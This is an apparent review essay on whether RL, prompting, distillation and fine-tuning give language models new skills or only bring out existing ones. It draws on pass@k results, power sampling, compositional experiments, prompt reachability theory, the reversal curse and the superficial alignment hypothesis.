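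The evidence that base models can reason through the hardest AIME problems consists of only a handful of solutions. The curves also cross on programming problems, and those results are more convincing because a program that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a lucky guess.

Scoring only final answers can also make a model look worse than it is. Du and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that had already been post-trained, with a short RL run. Its strict score, which required the right number inside the expected answer tags, rose from 5.0% to 17.5%. Its lenient score, which accepted the right number without the tags, rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. Most of the improvement in the strict score therefore came from the model learning to use the tags rather than getting better at mathematics.

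### Sampling in place of training

If RLVR only makes good existing solutions more likely, a better way of drawing answers from the base model should give the same gain with no training at all. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to do this by raising the probability of each whole answer to a power:

$$P_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y'} P_\theta(y' \mid x)^{\alpha}}.$$

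Karan and Du used $\alpha = 4$, so an answer twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. Lowering the temperature also favours probable text, but it works one token at a time and takes no account of where a token leads. Suppose opening with token A leads to one possible answer, with a probability of 40%, and opening with token B leads to three, with a probability of 20% each. With $\alpha = 2$, the power method gives A a weight of $0.4^2 = 0.16$ and B a weight of $3 \times 0.2^2 = 0.12$, so A is more likely. The matching low temperature gives A a weight of $0.4^2 = 0.16$ and B a weight of $0.6^2 = 0.36$, so B is more likely. Karan and Du think this difference matters for reasoning because a likely step can still lead only to poor solutions.

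Nobody can compute the sum over all possible answers, so the method approximates it. The model writes a block of text, picks a random position, and rewrites everything after it. It then keeps either the old version or the new one, using a rule that favours the more probable version. After ten attempts, it moves on to the next block. The procedure generates about nine times as many tokens as an ordinary answer.

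On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 69.0% at low temperature, 74.8% with power sampling and 78.5% after GRPO. Power sampling therefore recovered 87% of the gain from training, although low temperature alone recovered 67%. On the programming test HumanEval, power sampling scored 57.3% and the trained model 53.7%. Its largest lead there, with Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, is weaker evidence because GRPO had made that model worse. *Power-SMC* (2026) introduced a faster sampler for the same target distribution, which matched or beat the original sampler in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test.

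*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, October 2026) found that power samplers don't reach their target distribution with realistic amounts of computation. Instead, they keep the candidate to which the base model assigns the highest probability. A much simpler method, which generates several answers in parallel and periodically keeps the most probable ones, reproduced most of the gain. Fine-tuning a model to match the target more closely gave inconsistent gains. The explanation that power sampling works by reaching its target distribution therefore looks wrong, but text to which a base model assigns high probability is still more often correct.

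*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested power sampling on harder problems. On MATH-500, it raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 71.1% to 73.5%, while the RL-trained version scored 84.4%. The gain is smaller than Karan and Du's partly because the baseline was already sampled at a temperature of 0.6. On AIME 2024 and 2025, power sampling gave no consistent improvement over always choosing the most probable token, and the share of answers that ended with no final result rose from 12% to 22%.

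Zhang and colleagues had the base model write each answer, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models disagreed about the most probable next token. This replaced only about 4% of the tokens. On 120 AIME problems, the base model averaged 10.0%, the trained model 19.3% and the combination 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the gain from training. Forcing only the opening word "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain, so on hard problems the later choices matter more than the first one.

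The base model can evidently produce nearly all the text of a good solution. But it needed the right choices supplied at the other 4% of positions, and accuracy reached only 14.7% when the base model's most probable token was used there instead. Whether those few choices count as a new ability or a better use of an existing one depends partly on how one defines ability. The base model did not make them reliably by itself, and searching for probable text did not find them.

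### Better steps and new combinations

The training runs in these comparisons were fairly short. Du and colleagues found that one apparent limit arose because the training schedule had shrunk the updates to almost nothing. When they continued for 2,000 more steps at a constant rate, the lenient score reached 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the starting model. Formatting can't explain a rise in that score, but the size of the gain is uncertain because the 95% intervals on their similar measurements are about 8 points either way. They also cite *ProRL*, a 2025 study of prolonged reinforcement learning, as evidence that long enough training can expand the range of problems a model solves. Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would take a model beyond its base model's abilities.

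There is a simple reason why practice on easy problems might unlock hard ones. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, start from a problem that takes five steps, all of which must be right. If the model gets each step right 30% of the time and the steps are independent, it solves the problem with probability

$$0.3^5 \approx 0.24\%.$$

If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, the chance of getting all five steps right becomes $0.7^5$, or about 17%. The model now solves the five-step problem about 70 times as often, although it has learned nothing specific to that problem.

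To test this, they invented four systems of symbols with their own rules, so that the models could not have memorised the answers. In one, each state is three letters, and combining two states adds the letters' positions in the alphabet, counting A as 0 and starting again at A after Z. Combining A, C, Z with B, B, C gives B, D, B. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with GRPO on single operations only, then tested them on 800 problems with two to five operations.

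They then looked at the test problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training. After training, 22.6% of these problems had a success rate of at least 12.5%, and the average success rate within that group was about 60%. The three-letter system has 17,576 possible states, so lucky guesses are unlikely to explain the improvement. Better formatting could explain part of it, as in Du and colleagues' short run, because the grader accepted only an exact answer in a box. But success on long problems also correlated with the product of the single-step success rates, at between 0.69 and 0.96, as would be expected if the model had improved at the individual steps.

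The training also made Llama and Gemma models worse at some of the single operations they had already mastered. The Qwen models declined much less.

This result contradicts Yue and colleagues less directly than it seems to, because the two studies use different thresholds for what a model can solve. A model with a 0.24% success rate on a problem fails all 128 attempts 73% of the time, and Wang, Li and colleagues would then count the problem as beyond its ability. The same model has a 92% chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts, so a test of that length would usually count the problem as already solvable. Zero successes in 128 attempts is compatible with a true success rate as high as 2.3%. Some of the "new" abilities are therefore probably old ones with very low success rates. For a user who can make 128 attempts, though, an increase in the success rate from 0.24% to 17% raises the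 chance of a solution from 27% to near certainty.

In another experiment, reported in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan and colleagues first taught models individual functions such as $f$ and $g$ but withheld the combination $f(g(x))$. According to Qu's *Primitives and Paths* (2026), reinforcement learning could then teach the combination, and what the models learned carried over to new settings. This is harder to describe as reweighting, because the models had not been taught to combine the functions, although the result still depends on their already knowing the individual functions.

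### Distillation and changes inside the network

Both sides agree more readily about distillation from a stronger model. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had distilled from its much larger reasoning model R1. The distilled version's pass@k was well above the base model's at every $k$ they tested. They did not use the same amount of training for distillation and reinforcement learning, so scale may explain part of the difference between the two methods' results.

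The training methods themselves may explain the difference. In RLVR, the model learns only from its own answers, so a solution it never writes can't be rewarded. In distillation, it learns from text that it might never have produced. This fits the earlier finding that steering a base model recovered most of what RL had added but very little of what distillation had added. Distillation needs a teacher that already has the ability, so it explains how one model acquires a skill from another but not how the teacher acquired it.

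Researchers have also looked for new ability inside the network. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) studied attention heads, the components that move information from one token's position to another. For each model, they mapped the circuit (the components that matter most for a given behaviour) and listed the heads that joined it only after post-training. During distillation and supervised fine-tuning, many heads joined the circuit and most stayed. During GRPO, few joined, and these entered and left the circuit as the reward rose and fell.

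The "new" heads already existed in the base model, and training changed whether they took part in the behaviour. Switching them off gave mixed results. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 30.0% to 26.6% in a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, a difference of one problem, but rose from 40.0% to 53.3% in the 7-billion-parameter version. Park and colleagues interpret their GRPO results as a better use of existing pathways, so the study is stronger evidence that distillation adds something than that reinforcement learning does.

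### Three starting points

Qu (November 2026) argues that the answer depends on what the base model can already do with the task. Qu proposes measuring, before training, how often the model produces a complete correct solution given a realistic number of attempts, and how reliably it carries out each necessary step when the prompt supplies everything else. Together, these measurements distinguish three cases.

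- **Amplification:** the model knows the steps and sometimes produces whole solutions. Reinforcement learning should raise pass@1 a lot and pass@k at large $k$ very little.
- **Composition-limited:** the model knows the steps but rarely or never joins them correctly. If training finds a first success, both pass@1 and large-$k$ scores should rise. If it doesn't, nothing happens, and the model first needs worked examples of the combination or rewards for partial progress.
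- **Acquisition-limited:** the model lacks one or more of the steps. Reinforcement learning on final results should fail, and the remedy is to teach the missing step by mid-training, supervised fine-tuning or distillation.

Qu built each case using two operations on five-digit strings. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, so 12345 becomes 23451. Operation G adds 3 to the first digit, so 12345 becomes 42345. Each test problem asked for a sequence of two to four operations that included both. The reward required every intermediate string to be right, which rules out lucky guesses. All the models then went through the same GRPO training. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B, in percent, with the scores after RL averaged over three runs.

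| Supervised training before RL | pass@1 before RL | pass@1 after RL | pass@64 before RL | pass@64 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F and G separately | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F and G, then 100 mixed sequences | 6.4 | 45.2 | 18.0 | 48.2 |
| F and G, then 300 mixed sequences | 75.1 | 98.8 | 89.3 | 100 |

The model in the second row carried out F and G perfectly when asked for one at a time, but reinforcement learning did not improve it because it never produced a full sequence that could earn a reward. A hundred examples of mixed sequences were enough for it to start earning rewards. Reinforcement learning then more than doubled its pass@64, extending the range of problems it solved in 64 attempts. The model in the last row was already good, and most of its gain was in pass@1.

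Google's Gemma-3-1B had a different outcome. Like the model in the second row, it had solved none of the test problems before reinforcement learning, but it averaged 47.6% afterwards. Qu found that Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those rare successes, which did not show up on the test problems, were enough to start the learning process.

The framework explains much of the disagreement. For current base models, GSM8K and MATH-500 are mostly cases of amplification, so studies that use them find that the base model could already solve the problems. Yuan and colleagues built a composition-limited case and found that training produced a new combination of skills. The problems used by Wang, Li and colleagues fall between the categories, because their models were unreliable at the individual steps and training made them more reliable.

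Qu acknowledges that measuring individual steps has not yet proved useful. Some models learned G only inside mixed sequences and scored almost nothing when asked for G by itself. Yet they sometimes used it correctly in a full solution, and they improved with reinforcement learning. In these experiments, whether a model ever succeeded during training predicted the outcome better than whether it knew the individual steps. The models had fewer than 2 billion parameters and the task was artificial. Splitting a real mathematics problem into steps that people agree on is much harder.

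### Skills that pretraining leaves out

If reinforcement learning depends on abilities a model already has, then the abilities that pretraining fails to produce matter a great deal. In Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models from scratch, with up to 8 billion parameters each, on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of text. One test listed the birth years of three people, such as 1987 for Ann. Three further statements each said that someone else was born in the same year as one of these people, for instance that Bob was born in the same year as Ann. The model then had to give Bob's birth year immediately, without writing out any reasoning.

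Guessing among the three years gives 33.3% accuracy, and no model reliably did better. The 8-billion-parameter models with the standard transformer design reached about 50% when the facts stood alone, but most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text surrounded the facts. These models did well on standard tests of knowledge and common sense, which did not reveal this weakness.

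Allen-Zhu argues that post-training tends to sharpen the skills a model already has and is a poor way to add missing ones. Allen-Zhu recommends adding simple reasoning examples to the data well before the model has trained on its first trillion tokens, so that its internal representations develop to support reasoning, and considers mid-training already late for this.

The experiments support the first half of that argument better than the second. They show that a great deal of ordinary text did not teach the skill, but Allen-Zhu tested only base models and did not try to add the skill afterwards. The models also had to answer without writing out any steps. A model that can write "Ann, 1987" before answering has to do two easy lookups instead of answering one hard question. Qu's models did write out their intermediate strings, and they needed only a hundred examples of a missing combination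 before reinforcement learning could improve their performance on it.

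## What a prompt can change and what only training can change

Most people who use a commercial model cannot retrain it, so they are limited to what a prompt can bring out. The developer can also change the weights, which can give the model skills that no prompt would bring out. Prompting often works better for individual facts, because models tend to reason more flexibly from a fact in the prompt than from one they learned in fine-tuning.

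### The outputs a prompt can reach

Control theory is the study of how far engineers can steer a system, such as an aircraft, with the inputs available to them. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) applies it to language models. For a model with fixed weights and some text $x_0$ that has to stay in its input, the reachable set contains every output the model would give for some prompt placed before $x_0$. The set is smaller if prompts are limited to at most $k$ tokens.

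This definition underlies the claim that prompting searches the reachable set while fine-tuning alters it. Rewording a prompt is a search for an input that leads to an output already in the set. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights and therefore the reachable set, which may gain some outputs and lose others.

Bhargava and colleagues searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that would make a chosen token a model's top prediction after a short Wikipedia passage. They tested three models with 7 to 40 billion parameters. They succeeded more than 97% of the time when the target was the token that came next in the article, and at least 85% of the time when it was one of the model's own 75 most likely tokens. When they drew targets evenly from the whole range, from most to least likely, they succeeded 46% of the time with Falcon-7b. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely after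 a prompt of four tokens or fewer. Among the targets they could reach, unlikely tokens did not need noticeably longer prompts than likely ones. An output's low default probability is therefore weak evidence that no prompt can produce it.

These percentages are lower bounds, because a failed search may have missed a prompt that works. The paper also proves an upper limit on what a prompt can correct in a single attention layer. If the fixed text pulls the layer's output too far from the target, no prompt of $k$ tokens can correct it, although the amount a prompt can correct grows in proportion to $k$.

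A model that cannot add can still output the right answer to a sum if the prompt contains it, as in "Repeat after me: 1251". A test of ability therefore needs one prompt that works on many inputs without containing the answers. Such a prompt is much harder to find, and *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) shows why with a simple count. If the vocabulary has only three tokens, and the prompt, the user's input and the reply are one token each, there are 27 ways to assign a reply to each possible input, but the three possible prompts can select at most three of them. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, a prompt of $k$ tokens can select at most $V^k$ behaviours, a limit that researchers also express in bits.

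### Why prompts bring out old skills more easily than new ones

Most of the theory deals with soft prompting and prefix-tuning, which are more powerful than written prompts. A model converts each token into a vector before processing it. In soft prompting, an algorithm optimises those vectors directly, so they need not correspond to any real word. Prefix-tuning does the same at every layer. A learned prefix can reproduce the effect of any text prompt, so any limit on what prefixes can do also applies to text prompts.

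Petrov and colleagues found one such limit in the attention mechanism. At each position, an attention layer computes a weighted average of vectors from the positions it can see, with weights that add up to 1. A prefix adds one more item to that average. If the layer's output at position $i$ was $t_i$, a prefix consisting of one vector $s$ changes it to

$$t_i' = a_i\,W_V s + (1 - a_i)\,t_i.$$

Here $a_i$ is the share of attention that the prefix takes, and $W_V$ is one of the model's fixed matrices. If a position gives 60% of its attention to one word and 40% to another, a prefix that takes half of the attention leaves them with 30% and 20%, so the ratio is still three to two. The prefix can push the output in the direction $W_V s$, but it cannot change the ratio of attention between the other words. Fine-tuning can, because it changes the matrices that set the attention weights.

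This was tested on very small transformers trained from scratch on lists of ten digits. The table shows how well a learned prefix worked.

| Skills the model already had | Task for the prefix | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sort ascending | Sort descending | 0% |
| Sort ascending, sort descending, add 1, add 2 | Any one of the four | 90–98% |
| The same four | Sort ascending, then add 1 | 93% |
| The same four | Count how often each digit occurs | 1% |

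Full fine-tuning taught the model in the first row to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but it then scored zero on ascending order. In the second row, the model had scored about 25% on each task without a prefix, because nothing in its input indicated which task to do. Petrov and colleagues think that the model computed all four answers in parallel and that the prefix selected which one it wrote. The third row shows that a prefix can also combine skills. Two attention layers are enough to count digits, but the model had never learned to do it.

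Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion from probability theory in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*. They treat a pretrained model as a Bayesian predictor that uses the prompt as evidence about which task from its training data it is facing. On this account, a good prompt makes the model more certain of the task, but some target tasks require changing the weights because no prompt is good enough.

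Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, proved two results that at first seem to conflict. The first is that there is a transformer that can closely approximate any function in a very broad class, given the right soft prompt for each. The class includes the Lipschitz functions, whose output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in their input. To prove this, they divided the inputs and outputs into a fine grid, which leaves a finite number of functions, and designed a network that contains all of them. The prompt acts as an index that selects one.

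Their other result concerns a given single-layer transformer, rather than one designed for the purpose. They constructed two training examples that no prompt of any length can make it fit. Both examples end in the same token but require different outputs there. Because the final token is the same, attention to the prompt adds a vector in the same direction in both cases, and only its size can differ. They chose the examples so that fitting both would require this vector to point in two incompatible directions. Changing the weights of the MLP, the layer's other main component, which processes each position separately, makes it easy to fit both examples. In experiments, adding prompt tokens stopped reducing the error after a certain length. Fine-tuning the MLP brought the error close to zero, and so did LoRA, which trains only a small addition to the weight matrices.

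The two results are compatible because they concern different networks. Prompting can make a network compute any function if someone has already built every function into its weights, but a network produced by ordinary training has only the functions it learned.

### How far the theorems apply to large models

The impossibility proof by Wang, Chauhan and colleagues covers only one layer, and they leave extending it to several layers for future work. Their result for deeper networks assumes that every block shrinks the differences between its inputs and that the prompt vectors stay below a certain size. A commercial model is unlikely to satisfy the first condition in every block.

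The formula from Petrov and colleagues also describes a single layer whose other inputs stay the same. In a deep network, a prefix changes what the first layer passes on, which can change the second layer's attention pattern. They show that these later changes are still more restricted than those fine-tuning can make. The digit-counting failure they reported occurred in a 40-layer model, so depth alone did not remove the limit.

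A larger obstacle to applying the results is that nobody has a list of the skills a large model learned in pretraining. Sorting in descending order was new to a model that had only sorted in ascending order, but a chatbot trained on trillions of tokens has seen both many times, along with many other tasks that a prompt could select or combine. The theorems show that prompts can't make a given network do some tasks, but they don't identify those tasks for any model in commercial use. The proofs also give little guidance about written reasoning.

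*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for some sets of questions, every transformer, whatever its depth, has at least one set of answers that no ordinary text prompt can make it give, even if the prompt is allowed to be much longer than the answers. It also proves that finding the best prompt is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Particular cases can still be easy, as with Olmo's cue, which a short search found.

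A prompt's effect also depends on its length relative to the answer's. If the prompt is far longer than the answer, it outweighs the question, and the model tends to give the same answer to any two questions that have the same length and last token. If the prompt is far shorter, it makes almost no difference to the average probability of the answer's tokens. Yu and colleagues conclude that short prompts do little for long tasks and recommend keeping the prompt's length in proportion to the answer's.

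The conclusion about short prompts is too strong for reasoning, because a short prompt can have a large effect through the text it causes the model to write. Suppose a prompt raises the probability of a good opening word from one in a thousand to nearly one. Over a 7,000-token answer, this raises the average log-probability by only $\ln(1000)/7000$, or about 0.001 per token. Yet fixing the opening nearly doubled Olmo's score on MATH-500.

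### Facts in a prompt and facts in the weights

Fine-tuning often does worse than prompting at giving a model a new fact. The best-known example is the reversal curse, which Berglund and colleagues described in 2023. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that is trained on "Alice's husband is Bob" but cannot then complete "Bob's wife is" with "Alice".

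A fair test of the reversal curse needs a relation that has an inverse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that the usual shorthand, "A is B" and "B is A", can mislead because the second statement doesn't always follow from the first. For example, a model that learns that every dog is an animal should not conclude that every animal is a dog.

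The way models are trained makes the reversal curse less surprising. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" makes "Bob" more likely after "Alice's husband is", but it does not train the model to predict "Alice" from "Bob". If the same sentence is in the prompt, attention can link a question about Bob to the sentence that mentions Alice. The model then needs only a general ability to invert a relation, which it already has from pretraining.

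*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) and *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (Zhang, Choshen and Andreas, 2025) both compare prompting with fine-tuning directly. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas tested Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters. They either put a passage in the prompt or fine-tuned the model on the passage for one step and then left it out of the prompt. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, the model answered 87.7% of questions correctly with the passage in the prompt and 47.3% after the fine-tuning step. For predicting how a Wikipedia text continued, the figures were 43.0% and 29.1%.

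One training step is a weak form of fine-tuning, so these gaps probably exaggerate the disadvantage of training in general. But they show how much more a model can get from reading a text once in its prompt than from one training step on it.

Zhang, Choshen and Andreas then tried to close the gap with meta-training. They adjusted the model's starting weights so that one later fine-tuning step on a passage would have nearly the same effect as putting the passage in the prompt. Accuracy on SQuAD after the step rose to 58.6%. When the step updated only a LoRA adapter, accuracy reached 72.0%, which closed about 61% of the original gap. Meta-training also helped a lot with reversed facts about invented people, such as "Evan Armstrong is the first person to visit Mars", though these remained harder to learn than facts whose order matched the question.

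The reversal curse is not inherent to this kind of model. By changing the mix of fine-tuning examples, Ma and colleagues raised a one-billion-parameter model's success rate on reversed questions from almost zero to 50%. They also proved that even a one-layer transformer can overcome the curse with the right training data.

A model trained to answer the reversed questions may have learned two separate facts rather than one it can use in both directions. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compares training methods that reduce the reversal curse. The methods worked only when training explicitly required the model to predict the name that had come first. Inside the networks, the forward and reverse versions appeared to be stored separately. If that is right, the training worked by supplying the missing direction, whereas a model given the fact in its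 prompt can infer it.

The reversal curse shows why a failure after fine-tuning is poor evidence that a model lacks an ability. The model can invert a relation when the fact is in the prompt, but fails when the fact is stored only in its weights. Prompting avoids this failure, but someone has to know which fact to supply each time.

### Writing a prompt into the weights

Changing a model's weights can also reproduce a prompt's effect. In *Prompt Baking*, Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) sampled answers from a model with a prompt in place, then trained a copy to give those answers the same probabilities without the prompt. They minimised the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions. Training took only five minutes for some prompts.

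On six tests of mathematics, programming and general reasoning, the baked models came within 1.4% of the accuracy that the original model reached with worked examples in its prompt. Baking in the examples for one test lowered accuracy on the others by at most 3.4%. Stopping the training early produced a weaker effect, so a model trained on an instruction to always be sad could be made only somewhat sad. Baked instructions also faded less over long conversations than the same instructions in a prompt.

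Baking complicates the claim that prompting searches the reachable set (the behaviours that some prompt can produce) while fine-tuning alters it. Bhargava and colleagues describe baking as moving the model's default behaviour within that set. Baking changes the weights, but the model ends up doing by default what a prompt could already make it do.

In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) went further and used no training. They gave a frontier model, such as Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, sixteen examples of a task and access to a small model's weights. The frontier model could run the small model up to 50 times and overwrite any of its weights, but it could not use gradient descent, the usual training procedure.

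In one experiment, the examples were sixteen worked solutions to GSM8K school word problems, and the instructions did not mention reasoning. The small model was Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Condition | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Original weights, plain question | 40.8% |
| Edited weights, plain question | 59.1% |
| Original weights, with a phrase asking for step-by-step work | 59.0% |
| Original weights, with sixteen worked solutions in the prompt | 67.4% |

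The edit made the small model reason step by step without being asked. In the closest match, a simple change to one matrix shifted the activations in almost the same direction as the phrase did, with a cosine similarity of 0.95 (1 means identical directions). The edited model still scored 8 points lower than the original model did with all sixteen solutions in its prompt, so the edit reproduced the effect of the instruction to reason but not everything the examples provided.

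A closer test of the edits used six simpler tasks, such as giving a word's opposite or a country's capital. The small model here, Qwen2.5-0.5B, scored between 0% and 3% on each task by default and averaged 89.3% with sixteen examples in the prompt. After a completed edit, it averaged between 88.5% and 93.0%, depending on which frontier model made the edit. Part of this improvement came from the frontier models' own knowledge, since they often added examples.

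Most edits copied the effect of the examples. The frontier model measured how the examples shifted the small model's activations at the end of the prompt, then wrote that shift into the weights. Claude Fable 5.1 typically changed only 8,512 of 494 million weights, and its edits usually worked only when the input had the expected format. When Skianis and Likas reworded the prompt as a question and answer, accuracy with those edits fell to 13%, while the original model with examples in its prompt still scored 89%.

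A few weight edits improved the small model more than examples in the prompt had. One task asked for the last letter of a word, which is hard for a model that reads whole tokens rather than letters. Qwen2.5-7B scored 68.5% on it with sixteen examples in the prompt and 99.3% after an edit by Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The edit derived the rule from the spelling of every token in the vocabulary and changed 2.7 billion weights. Its effect on the activations had little in common with that of the examples, so it did more than copy a prompt into the weights. But a better prompt might have worked better than these sixteen examples, so the result doesn't prove that prompting can't solve the task.

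### What instructions change inside a model

A prompt might improve an answer by changing how the model represents the input or how it uses that representation when it writes. Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, tried to separate the two in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models. They used five yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical. They posed each question in three forms: with the instruction before the sentence, with the instruction after it, and with four solved examples instead of an instruction.

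They then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the correct answer from a model's activations. Across the three forms, probe accuracy varied by at most 0.7 percentage points either way on the sentence's own tokens, and by up to 2.2 points on the tokens of the model's answer. Only the information in the answer tokens tracked the model's accuracy, with a correlation of 0.62 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with −0.15 for the sentence tokens.

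A correlation could have some other cause, so Waldis and colleagues also blocked attention to the instruction. Accuracy fell when no later token could attend to the instruction, but barely changed when they blocked only the sentence tokens from attending to it. The instruction therefore had its effect mainly at the point where the model produced its answer.

This fits the results from the small sorting models, where a prefix selected among answers that the network seemed to compute anyway. It also suggests that models sometimes answer wrongly because they fail to use relevant information they hold. But the evidence covers only short judgements, and a probe's accuracy can stay the same even if the representation changes in ways the probe doesn't measure.

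In longer answers, the distinction between input and output blurs because the model's earlier output becomes part of its input. An instruction that affects only what the model writes can then change the whole procedure it uses to reach an answer.

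## How little information unlocks an ability

In the weight-editing experiments, changing 8,512 of a small model's 494 million weights took it from almost no correct answers on simple tasks to about 90%. This alone doesn't show that the model already had the ability, because 8,512 weights at 16 bits each take up 17 kilobytes, enough for a list of every country and its capital. Judging whether it did requires comparing how much information the task needs with how much of it the change could have supplied. Researchers first approached this by counting training examples, and more recently by counting bits.

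### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training only teaches it which format to use with people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis, using "alignment" to mean training a model to act as an assistant. If the hypothesis is right, a small set of examples should be enough for that later training.

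"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 prompts and answers. Of these, 750 came from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. Crowd workers then compared the model's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other models. They rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and usually preferred them to those of a LLaMA model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

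In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) used prompting instead of training. They had the chat version of Llama-2-7B answer 1,000 prompts and checked how the base model ranked each token in the answers. The base model ranked the token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. Most of the tokens that differed concerned style or caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry". They then put the same prompt, made up of a system message and three example exchanges, before every question. With this prompt, the strongest base models they tested matched or beat their post-trained versions in ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and clarity.

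Agreement on most tokens doesn't prove that the remaining difference is simple. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with chess in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*. A weak engine might choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, but it could still be hard to know which moves to change. They therefore looked for the simplest change that would make a base model follow instructions.

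Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned base models on answers with the instructions removed, so the models could not learn which answer belonged to which instruction. The models followed instructions anyway. A judge model chose the fine-tuned models' answers over those of a conventionally trained model more than 40% of the time, where 50% would mean that the two were equally good. Base models without the training won less than 10% of the time. The researchers also found that, after an instruction, a base model already assigns a higher probability to a good answer to it than to a good answer to a randomly chosen instruction, but assigns an even higher probability to other text, such as further questions.

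Training on a single narrow task often had a similar effect. A model fine-tuned only on school mathematics still responded to a request for tiramisu with a mostly normal recipe. Training on chess games did not have this effect. The last experiment used no training, only three rules that adjusted the base model's probabilities, written in about 20 lines of Python. The rules made the answer more likely to end as it grew longer, made a few words and symbols less likely, and penalised words the answer had already used. Llama-2-7B with these rules beat a version fine-tuned on the LIMA examples about 24% of the time. This makes it a poor assistant, but it shows that a very short set of rules can bring out some instruction following.

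### Style levels off early, accuracy keeps rising

Nearly all of this evidence rests on which answers people or judge models prefer. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, showed that such preferences can favour a much less accurate model. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 school word problems from GSM8K. On new GSM8K problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the GSM8K copy got 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers, it preferred the LIMA copy 84% of the time and the GSM8K copy in fewer than 1% of cases.

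They also fine-tuned several base models on growing sets of examples for mathematics, programming, instruction following and questions that take several steps. Accuracy $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as a power law,

$$P \propto D^{1/b},$$

where $b$ is a constant fitted to each model and task. In mathematics and multi-step questions, formatting errors had mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, while reasoning errors continued to fall. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification.

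Their results do rule out the strong claim that a few examples bring a model to its best score. They don't show that the later examples taught new abilities, because more practice could also make a model use an old ability more reliably. The dispute over reinforcement learning involves the same ambiguity, as does one of their own tests, which used questions about 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's training cutoff. Fine-tuning on multi-step questions that contained none of these events raised accuracy on the direct questions from 8% to 32%. The training can't have supplied the facts, so the model must have held some of them already or become better at guessing and at giving answers in the expected form.

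### The shortest program that does the task

Both sides were arguing about "knowledge" and "capabilities" without defining them. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace these words with a length in bits. Take a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$. The task's complexity given the model is

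$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\,\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}.$$

Here $P_\theta$ is a computer program $P$ that can use the model's weights. If the task is GSM8K and the target is 90%, the complexity is the length of the shortest program that solves 90% of the problems with the model's help. Without the model, the program would presumably be very long, because it would need to interpret ordinary English. In these terms, the hypothesis is that many tasks of practical interest are complex without a pretrained model and simple with one.

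No algorithm can compute this minimum in general, but any program that reaches the target gives an upper bound. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built programs in Python from three existing ways of adapting a model:

- A prompt program contains a compressed prompt, which it unpacks and places before each question.
- A data program contains compressed training examples. It unpacks them, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the questions.
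- A weight program contains a small set of trained weights, such as a LoRA adapter, and adds them to the model.

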